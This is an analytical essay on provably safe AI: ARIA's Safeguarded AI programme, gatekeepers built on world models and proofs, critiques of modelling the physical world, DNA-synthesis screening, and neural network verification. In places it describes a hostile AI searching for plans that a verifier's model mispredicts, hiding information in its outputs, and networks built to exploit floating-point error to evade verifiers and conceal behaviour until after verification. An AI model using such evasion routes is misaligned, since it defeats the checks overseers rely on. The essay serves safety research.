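The bound fails if the true theory, or something close to it, is not among the candidates. It is also useless if w is tiny, because it can then exceed 1. Choosing how improbable a theory must be before the gatekeeper ignores it is therefore a safety decision.

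Another obstacle is that nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a realistic set of theories, so a neural network has to estimate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the right values as the network grows and trains for longer. But a gatekeeper needs an estimate of the current error, which they suggest getting by sampling. They place a world model of this kind at Level 2, or at Level 4 if it passes further checks.

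A prediction can also cause harm by influencing the people who read it, even if the predictor takes no other action. The theorems in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* address that danger.

### ARIA's programme

The largest attempt to build a gatekeeper of this kind began at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, and Dalrymple was its first director. According to its 2024 thesis, the programme aimed to show that an AI under proved limits could perform better and more reliably than existing methods in at least one narrow domain. Candidate domains included power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

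The larger aim was a political agreement among rival developers and governments to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. According to the thesis, they might agree if the method could make the world safe enough from rogue AI in less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones in the meantime. These figures came from a simplified game-theoretic model, so they illustrate the argument more than they support it.

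Most of the early money went into theory and planning. ARIA's list of projects includes 22 on theory, most of them at universities. Together, they were to define a language in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and proofs. Existing languages each suit one kind of system, such as chemical processes or computer networks, but a power grid during an epidemic involves several kinds. The University of Oxford describes one project that develops a theory for keeping systems safe when their autonomous components behave unpredictably. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further £14.2 million for software developers to turn the theory into usable tools. By April 2025, nine teams were also working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

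ARIA had set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for one non-profit to adapt AI models to the gatekeeper workflow, but it cancelled the award in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than expected, so most of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce seemed likely to arrive anyway. Applications were about to close, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

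ARIA next dropped a second round of funding for applications in power grids and similar systems, according to its programme page, though existing projects could finish. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. They were based on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA considers that hypothesis refuted.

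### The 2026 thesis

Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme in 2026, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over as director. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme moved the £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof because AI had advanced faster than expected. She also writes that the programme now tries to make society more resilient because international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time.

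The first reason has held up well. By autumn 2026, general-purpose AI models were writing proofs about software on a scale no specialised programme had reached. ARIA would therefore have spent its money on something AI companies were already building.

The second reason changes what the programme protects against. A gatekeeper limits only the AI behind it. A grid operator that puts its own controller behind one gets a safer controller, but remains exposed to an attacker who uses an unrestricted AI. If every developer used gatekeepers, the attacker would have no unrestricted AI to use. Without an agreement that they all will, it makes sense to strengthen the software under attack, since this helps no matter whose AI the attacker uses. But stronger software doesn't solve the problem of limiting the harm done by an AI that people have deliberately put in charge of something.

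Ammann's new thesis still includes plans for tools that can express an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and it lists energy, transport and medical devices as later uses. It describes cybersecurity as the initial focus because the need is urgent and HACMS showed that verified software can withstand expert attackers. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for the later uses.

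The call for cybersecurity proposals came out on 20 May 2026 and had separate tracks for defenders and attackers. The defenders build important software components and prove their main security properties, with AI doing much of the work. According to ARIA's funding page, they work in eight-week cycles, and an independent team attacks the results. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann suggests targets such as browsers, operating systems, the software used to train AI, and proof checkers themselves.

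ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call is still open to other teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect says each award is £2.5 million to £3.5 million.

### Which parts have worked, and where

The whole framework already works for some software. When Anthropic and Theorem verified open-source libraries, the world model was a description of the processor and of Linux, the specification was that the program never crashes or misuses memory, and the verifier was Rocq. But the world being modeled was a computer, which people designed to follow exact rules, and the harm was a program error.

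Engineers have also applied formal methods to physical systems with a few well-understood variables. Dalrymple and colleagues cite handmade world models for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and guarantees that robots will avoid collisions. Engineers use the same reasoning to build shields for systems with a limited number of states.

ARIA has not reported a power grid, supply chain or clinical trial operating under a proved limit on harm. Its pharmaceutical supply-chain team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their work and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. This is useful preparation for a gatekeeper, but the team has not yet built one. At least seven of the 22 theory projects have closed, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

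The theory is more developed than the tools. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that the definition of the modelling language would run to hundreds of pages and was due in September. Programmers had begun work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs as many AI agents build them together. Dalrymple expected useful tools by the end of 2027, but said that people could not yet try anything for modelling the physical world.

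The more ambitious levels of the framework therefore remain proposals. They include audited models of large parts of the world, comprehensive specifications of harm, and a learned predictor with a known error. Dalrymple and colleagues foresaw that narrow successes might come first and argued that they would still be valuable. Their examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

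### Dalrymple's later view

Dalrymple still thinks the original plan is technically possible but no longer considers it politically realistic. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI only safely. Dalrymple dropped that assumption mainly because of reports that China is trying to build its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Even if the effort fails, China's leaders have enough reason to expect success that a joint slowdown no longer appeals to them. However, Dalrymple thinks the United States and China could agree to keep the most capable models away from the general public.

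The method would also come too late. In 2022 Dalrymple predicted that it would take five to ten years to develop, which some colleagues thought wildly optimistic. Dalrymple now says that it would have to be ready already to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

The new plan accepts that rogue AI will exist and relies on well-behaved AI systems to outnumber it. The well-behaved systems would use formal proofs to show one another that their software and designs are sound, so that they could cooperate in defence without blind trust. Dalrymple now puts the probability of an AI catastrophe below 5%, largely because recent models seem wiser in conversation than earlier ones. Dalrymple says this evidence is too personal to pass on to anyone else, which makes it a weak basis for a plan that depends on a majority of powerful AI systems behaving well.

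The case for verified artefacts does not depend on that foundation. Dalrymple compares an unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a reactor. People would keep the AI in a sealed computing environment and take out only finished products with proofs, such as a program or a small neural network that does one job. For physical products, the proof could show that a factory can make only one thing. If an AI designs a robotic factory for protective masks, for example, people would want to know that the factory cannot make drones. That limit is much easier to specify than "do no harm".

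A world model in Dalrymple's sense has to support proofs of statements such as "the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", not produce a forecast. This is Dalrymple's answer to the common doubt that nobody can simulate the world accurately for years ahead. An AI might need an enormously complicated argument to prove such a statement, with neural networks doing some of the calculations. People would only have to check the argument's scientific assumptions, not follow the argument itself. Dalrymple thinks this check might take hundreds of thousands of scientists, even with AI's help.

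A proof that an AI's output meets its specification still leaves the AI some freedom, as in the sorting program that could leak secrets through the order of equally priced items. To remove that freedom, Dalrymple proposes asking only questions with a single right answer. A request for a mask design would set the cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape. The AI would have to prove that its design is the single best one under those rules. It could then not hide anything in the details, because any change would make the answer wrong.

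This closes the gap almost completely. The AI could still decide whether to answer and how long to take, which might carry a little information. The single best design could also be harmful if the rules left out something important, such as whether the mask burns easily. The method also works only for tasks that people could specify this tightly, which Dalrymple estimates account for 5% to 12% of economic output. For the rest, including most work that involves advising or persuading people, a company that wanted to benefit from a powerful AI would have to let it act without such a proof.

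## Can the outside world be modelled well enough for such a proof?

A proved limit on harm applies to the world model, so it protects people only as far as the model matches the world. Engineers can closely model a processor or a tank with a pump. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can do the same for the harms people fear most from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or mass manipulation. They are largely right about those harms, but their objection is much weaker for machines that people design and control.

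Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, asked for harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* (If Anyone Builds It) rejects that standard, even though it warns that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers rush ahead. It argues that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the real world works.

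### Dickson's limitations

Andrew Dickson set out the objection in detail in 2024, in reply to Tegmark and Omohundro and to Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson starts from the premise that proofs are about symbols. Formal verification helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but it guaranteed only that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. It did not cover the descent or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software.

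The first limitation Dickson describes is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which to prove what a physical system will do. At best, people can prove things about rough approximations over short periods. Dickson's test case is self-driving cars. Although lives depend on them, companies have invested heavily in them, and engineers use formal methods on parts of their software, no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

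*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier version of this worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a safety proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws that govern everything at everyday energies, and that the open questions concern places such as those near black holes. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a specification can require the system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. These replies address Goertzel's worry better than Dickson's. Nobody can calculate from the laws of particle physics how a human cell will respond to a new drug, so scientists use simplified theories and measured values, and each simplification can add an error.

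The second limitation is that the most serious threats are too complex to model because they involve human bodies, minds and societies. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so someone modelling misinformation would not even know whose minds to include.

The third limitation is missing data. Even perfect laws predict the future only from a known starting state. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain about a millionth the size of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even with perfect physics, one would need facts about human cells to know whether a molecule is poisonous. They would infer those facts from observations and allow cautiously for whatever remained unknown. Dickson objects that getting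 such data deserves more than a footnote, because it is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

Omohundro has a good reply, which is that a proof does not always need a simulation or exact data. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with velocity v and distance x from its resting point. Without friction, its energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² is at most E, and so x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. If k is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 1 joule, the weight will stay within 10 centimetres of its resting point forever. Nobody has to know where it started. The energy plays the same role as an invariant in a proof about software. The method depends on finding such a quantity, though, and nobody knows of one for an immune system or an electorate that would rule out harm.

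The fourth limitation is that AI will probably not remove these obstacles in time. Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but to transform modelling and measurement only once it became superintelligent, which would be too late. The evidence so far fits this prediction. AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce, but ARIA has not yet reported a physical system operating under a proved limit on harm.

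The fifth limitation is that a proof about a design does not automatically apply to a deployed system. Someone who buys a machine with a safety proof cannot easily check that it matches the one in the proof, including its wiring, and has no hidden backdoors. A person using a chatbot over the internet cannot see what system is running. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous, intrusive inspections, which AI companies would probably refuse and which could create security risks of their own.

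Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases the cryptographic keys it needs to operate. This would make it harder to alter the hardware secretly, but the sensors would also have to behave as modelled. One of the unsolved problems their paper lists is how to limit the error introduced by treating a physical device as a computation.

### What an error in the model costs

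In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a developer with a proof about a world model still has to convince people that the model is accurate enough: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time on the threats themselves, asking what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the model. Let P(H) be the probability of harm in the model and Q(H) the probability in reality. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If that distance is at most d, the two probabilities of harm also differ by at most d. If the verifier has proved that P(H) is at most e, then

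Q(H) ≤ P(H) + d ≤ e + d.

Suppose the proved limit e is 0.000001, or one in a million, and d is 0.01. The bound on real harm is then 0.010001, or about 1%. Reducing e to one in a billion would still leave the bound at about 1%. The real risk can be that high, because the model's whole error may fall on the harmful outcomes. For example, if a model is accurate except that it leaves out a fire that breaks out in 1% of cases, d is 0.01 and the real risk is about 1%.

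Whether 1% matters depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that sometimes drops a box, but a proof that allows it is close to worthless for a machine that could start a pandemic, as Dickson points out.

People seldom know d. To estimate it, they have to observe the real system, and rare harms require a very large number of observations. After n independent trials without harm, one can be 95% confident that the probability of harm is below roughly 3/n, so ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about three million harmless trials. Nobody can run that many trials on a national power grid. Anyone who could would have a direct limit on the probability of harm and much less need for the model. Conditions also change after the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to sharing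 the road with them.

Errors build up over time as well. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If a policy is provably safe in the model for n steps, it will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 for each hour, the guarantee is 99.8% over a day but falls to about 42% over a year, because the hourly risks add up, as the risk of a blackout did in the grid controller example.

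### Why an AI's search makes the error worse

The value of d also depends on what the AI does. A model may be very accurate for actions people have often tried but badly wrong for ones nobody has tried.

Suppose an AI is looking for a cheaper way to run a chemical plant and finds 10,000 plans that pass verification. The model is right about 9,990 of them, but for the other ten it omits a reaction that causes an explosion half the time. If the AI picked a plan at random, the risk of an explosion would be 1 in 2,000. But the AI picks the cheapest plan, and those ten may be the cheapest because they leave out a cooling step that the model wrongly represents as unnecessary, in which case the risk is 1 in 2.

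The AI in this example is not trying to cause an explosion, but a hostile AI could deliberately search for such plans, and the verifier would not stop it. The verifier rejects plans that the model predicts are dangerous, so any dangerous plan that passes is one whose effects the model predicts incorrectly.

The same problem affects one of Omohundro's favourite examples. The world has about five million bridges, and they very rarely fail, because engineers have reliable design rules. Omohundro suggests writing those rules in a formal language so that an AI could prove that its design follows them. One critic replied that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still design one that did. Such a proof would usefully catch an AI's careless mistakes, but it would be weak protection against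 sabotage.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two general answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to Hatfield-Dodds, since a list of threats also relies on assumptions, and outsiders can challenge an assumption more easily once it is written down. But this reply does not show that a proof adds much when d is far larger than e.

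Their other, less convincing answer is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be predicting the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every route. The attacker's predictions may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can inspect.

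### The dispute over DNA synthesis machines

A DNA synthesis machine builds DNA from a sequence of letters that a customer supplies. These machines are valuable in medicine and research, but someone could also use one to make part of a pathogen. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, and they propose two safeguards. AI design tools would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety". Dalrymple and colleagues similarly imagine a system that could verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a cautious limit.

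Hatfield-Dodds says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists do not even know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person requires simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A proof might avoid simulation, as the spring proof does, but it would need a general law connecting DNA sequences with harm, and biologists have none. The harm also depends on what people do with the DNA afterwards.

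Defenders of the framework thought Dickson had attacked its most extreme version. Elsewhere in their paper, Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Omohundro's reply to Dickson was also narrower: a machine would make a sequence only if it carried a digital signature from a regulator or a secure database of approved sequences. People would decide which sequences to approve, and the proof would show that the machine follows those decisions. This is a real and sensible retreat from "provably safe for humans".

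The narrower property is easy to state. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US government's health-preparedness agency, recommends examining orders in windows of 50 nucleotides, the letters of the sequence. Let D be a list of forbidden 50-letter sequences. In its simplest form, the property is that for every order s,

the machine makes s only if no 50-letter stretch of s is in D.

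An order of 1,000 letters has 951 such stretches, and a program can check them all. Engineers could prove that the control software never skips the check, just as they prove other facts about programs. Requiring a signature is stricter, because the machine then rejects any order that nobody has approved.

Biology enters the proof only through the choice of D. ASPR defines sequences of concern as all sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, and experts have to decide which ones do. If they overlook a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it and the proof will still be valid.

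Some formal work on screening already exists. SecureDNA lets laboratories check orders against a database of hazards while keeping both the orders and the database secret. Cryptographers had proved properties of its abstract design. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, examined the protocols it actually used. The written descriptions were incomplete, so the researchers worked out the details partly from the source code. They then used a tool that finds every essentially different way a protocol can run when an attacker controls the network.

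A step that should have let both sides confirm each other's identity worked in only one direction, which weakened the protection of the hazard database. Sherman and colleagues designed and verified a repair, which SecureDNA adopted in version 1.1.0. The study is good evidence that formal methods can improve screening, but it addressed how the parties confirm each other's identity and did not review the biology used to decide which DNA is dangerous.

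Screening also protects nobody if a laboratory chooses not to do it. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* made screening a condition of US government research funding, but an executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace that framework. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) calls the way forward uncertain. The advocacy group ARI (2026) summarises a bill that would require screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and by manufacturers of the machines. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports an open letter from scientists and former officials who also want a legal requirement. Without one, malicious buyers would avoid the verified machines that careful buyers choose.

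### Working with an imperfect model

A model does not have to be accurate if, for every action a, its probability of harm is at least as high as the real one. A proof that the model's probability is at most e then shows that the real probability is also at most e, with no d to add.

For example, a robot arm takes half a second to stop. Predicting what a person nearby will do is difficult, but nobody can run faster than about 13 metres a second. If the arm starts to stop whenever somebody comes within 6.5 metres of its reach, no one can get to it while it is moving. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of worst-case reasoning for people in general, and the power-grid example used it for the data centre. It makes the arm less useful, since few factories could keep 6.5 metres clear around every arm. Assuming that people walk at no more than 2 metres a second reduces the distance to 1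 metre, but then the proof no longer covers somebody who runs.

This works when people know a physical upper limit, such as a top speed or the capacity of a cable. It doesn't work for a chatbot, because under a model in which readers might do anything, every answer would count as dangerous and the gatekeeper would block them all.

Another option is to require the proof to hold in each of several models. The real risk is then at most e plus the distance from reality to the closest model in the set. Adding models can only reduce that distance. This works well when scientists understand a process but don't know one of its numbers, such as how fast a known disease spreads. It does not help with a mechanism that nobody has thought of, because none of the models will include it.

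Monitors that hand control to a backup can catch some of what the models miss, but only if the sensors detect the problem early enough for the backup to make the system safe. A power grid often gives some warning, because its frequency drifts when supply and demand do not match, but a drug that causes cancer ten years later gives none. A backup also cannot undo the spread of a virus or a rumour.

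The last option is to restrict proofs to engineered domains, where people have designed the parts to behave predictably. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions and that the US aviation regulator has since adopted. The proof covered part of the problem and assumed that the aircraft would respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. Advocates of provable safety have also focused more on software. A later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, promotes "vericoding", in which a person writes a specification and an AI writes the program and its proof.

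The replies cover some domains much better than others:

| Domain | Which replies help | What stays outside the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Software and digital chips | Restriction to an engineered domain | Physical faults and attacks on the hardware |
| Robots, aircraft and factories | Cautious limits, and monitors with a backup | Failures that nobody listed |
| Power grids and supply chains | Sets of models and monitors, for limited periods | Shared causes of failure, and unexpected decisions by people |
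| DNA synthesis | Restriction to checking a list or a signature | Whether the list is right |
| Medicine and ecosystems | Sets of models, mostly for estimates | Unknown mechanisms and delayed effects |
| Persuasion and politics | None of them to any great extent | Almost everything that matters |

### Designing systems so that people can verify them

Omohundro thinks critics too often ask whether existing systems can be verified. Engineers can instead design new ones with verification in mind. For instance, nobody can predict how long some searches will take, but a program that stops searching after ten seconds and uses a safe default has a provable limit on its running time. The synthesiser that requires a signature is similar, because it replaces a question about biology with one about software.

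The approach has limits even for machines. In 2024 a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro suggested that provable designs could help prevent such accidents. Another participant in the discussion asked what a proof about the ship's power supply would look like. At the level of basic physics it would be hopelessly complicated, and at the level of a circuit diagram it would be trivial, because power sources in such diagrams are assumed never to fail. A useful proof would have to cover a list of threats that someone had specified. Omohundro accepted that proofs cannot prevent physical failures and said the aim was to limit their probability and the damage they cause.

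That is a reasonable aim for ships, synthesisers and power stations, which people can redesign. Human bodies and societies cannot be redesigned this way, so people can only restrict the machines that affect them. Replacing those machines will also take a long time. Omohundro expects society to keep its insecure power-grid controllers, telephone networks and voting machines until some major event forces it to replace them, and he wants verified designs to be ready by then.

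## Can a neural network itself be proved safe?

Nobody can prove that a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, is safe. Such models are far too big for existing methods, and nobody has formally defined what "safe" would mean for them. Researchers have proved facts about networks with up to 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only simple ones. Proofs about neural networks do seem to avoid one problem with proofs about physical systems such as power grids, which need a model of the system that may be wrong. A neural network is already a mathematical function, and its developers know every number in it.

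### What network verifiers prove

Most network verifiers try to prove robustness, which means that a small change to an input never changes the output by more than a set limit. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces the interest in robustness to Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered that even the most accurate networks lack it. A change to an image's pixels that was too small for people to notice could change a network's answer.

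Let x be an image and ε the largest permitted change to any of its colour values. A classifier is robust at x if

for every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, the label of x′ is the label of x.

A common choice for ε is 1/255, one step on the usual scale of brightness. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can go down a step, stay the same or go up a step, there are more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ possible images, so testing them all is impossible. A proof can cover them all, but it applies only to images this close to one original, and it doesn't show that the network's label is right.

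Many networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and so replace negative numbers with zero. Deciding whether some permitted input makes such a network violate a property is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network, but finding one is as hard as solving 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false makes them all hold. Nobody knows a method for this that is always fast.

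A short construction turns any such puzzle into a network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. In that case ReLU(c − a − b) is 1, and in the other seven cases it is 0. The network's inputs can also be fractions, so it needs a penalty for those. For x between 0 and 1,

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. A network that adds up all these terms can output 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach 0 would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

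This applies to the worst case, and many real problems are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 competing tools answered every one correctly.

### How a verifier bounds the output

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound it, records only the smallest and largest value at each step. For x between 0 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that the difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are loose because the method doesn't keep track of the fact that both terms are the same number.

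A linear relaxation keeps that information by bounding each unit with straight lines in x. Here x is never negative, so ReLU(x) = x and the difference is x − x = 0.

Now let x range from −1 to 1. ReLU bends at 0, so no single line fits it, but it stays below (x + 1)/2 and above x/2. For an upper bound on f, the verifier uses the upper line for the first term and the lower line for the second:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2.

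In the same way, f(x) is at least −1/2. This is better than interval arithmetic, which still gives −1 to 1, but it is not enough to prove, for example, that f stays below 0.1.

The verifier then splits the problem into cases, a method known as branch-and-bound. If x is between −1 and 0, both terms are 0. If x is between 0 and 1, both are x. These two cases cover every input, so the difference is always 0. In a large network, each unit whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. With good bounds, the verifier settles most cases without splitting them further. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

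### How large a network can be

Alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182 others. The table gives its results on six sets of questions.

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
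| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools now handle the older problems better. Some of the collision-avoidance questions originally took days, and a few never finished. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 questions are much easier because they allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are more than a thousand times smaller than VGG-16 but harder to verify, because transformers, the kind of network behind language models, combine their numbers in more complicated ways. These transformers had already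 been simplified and cut to two or three layers.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier trained to resist changes of up to 2/255. It labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the labels for 66.0% were both correct and robust. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design scored 57.2% and 35.5%.

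Frontier models are much larger. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

Language models also have a vast number of possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only runs the model and checks its answers may have to try every one. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, uses a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten tokens. A verifier that examines the weights can treat many inputs together, but only if somebody can describe the set compactly.

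Researchers have therefore studied narrower questions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text can change GPT-2's next token. Its method is approximate, so it multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the test cases at one size of change, but some certificates in the tests were wrong. With a factor of 2, none in the tests were wrong, but the share certified fell to 40%. The larger factor makes the certificates more reliable, but they are still not proofs because it was chosen by testing.

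*BEAVER* (2025) calculates proved limits on how likely a language model is to give a forbidden response to one prompt. Suppose the verifier has checked responses with a total probability of 97%, made up of 95% for allowed responses and 2% for forbidden ones. Any of the remaining 3% could be forbidden, so the true risk is between 2% and 5%. Checking more responses narrows the range. This is practical for one prompt at a time, but a developer would need a guarantee for prompts nobody has written yet.

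AI may improve the verifiers. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions, and its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The competition has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of questions in the main track, and a year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets. Verifying a frontier model would still take a far larger advance than any the competitions have shown.

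### Rounding errors and mistaken verifiers

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because the format keeps only about seven significant digits. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and so get different results.

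Someone could exploit floating-point error to defeat a verifier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that broke robustness claims a verifier had made. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes networks built to detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier tested was vulnerable. A hostile designer could use the same method to hide dangerous behaviour until after verification.

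The error resembles the one in Bentley's binary search, where the proof assumed unlimited integers. The remedy is also similar, since the verifier has to model the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors. But Szász and colleagues argue that covering every way a deployed network might do its calculations takes much more computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of network code with known answers for testing whether verifiers handle the actual program correctly.

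Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while the winner reported 123. These questions could not be used to check whether those proofs were right, because the alpha-beta-CROWN team, which had proposed the questions, had removed most of those with known violations. ACT made ten errors on other sets of questions.

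The organisers hope eventually to require a proof with each positive answer, so that people would not have to trust the verifier. Passing such proofs to a general proof assistant is difficult, and Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the assistant.

### Networks that certify controllers

Controllers are easier to prove safe, because a network that steers a drone can be small and engineers can state what it should do. They often want to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to a target state after a disturbance. They can do this by finding a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falls as the system moves. The energy of a spring with friction behaves roughly this way, which is why the spring comes to rest.

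Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, give an example with two variables that change at the rates

dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y.

The target is x = y = 0, and the proof must cover every starting point within a distance of 100 from it. The obvious candidate, V = x² + y², changes at the rate 2x²(y − 1) − 2y². At x = y = 10 this rate is +1,600, so V rises and the candidate fails.

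V = x² + 2,500y² works. Its rate of change is

2x²(y − 1) − 5,000y².

If y is at most 1, the first term is zero or negative, so the total is negative everywhere except at the target. If y is more than 1, then y − 1 is at most y²/4, so the first term is at most x²y²/2, which is less than 5,000y² because x² is below 10,000. The total is therefore negative in this case too.

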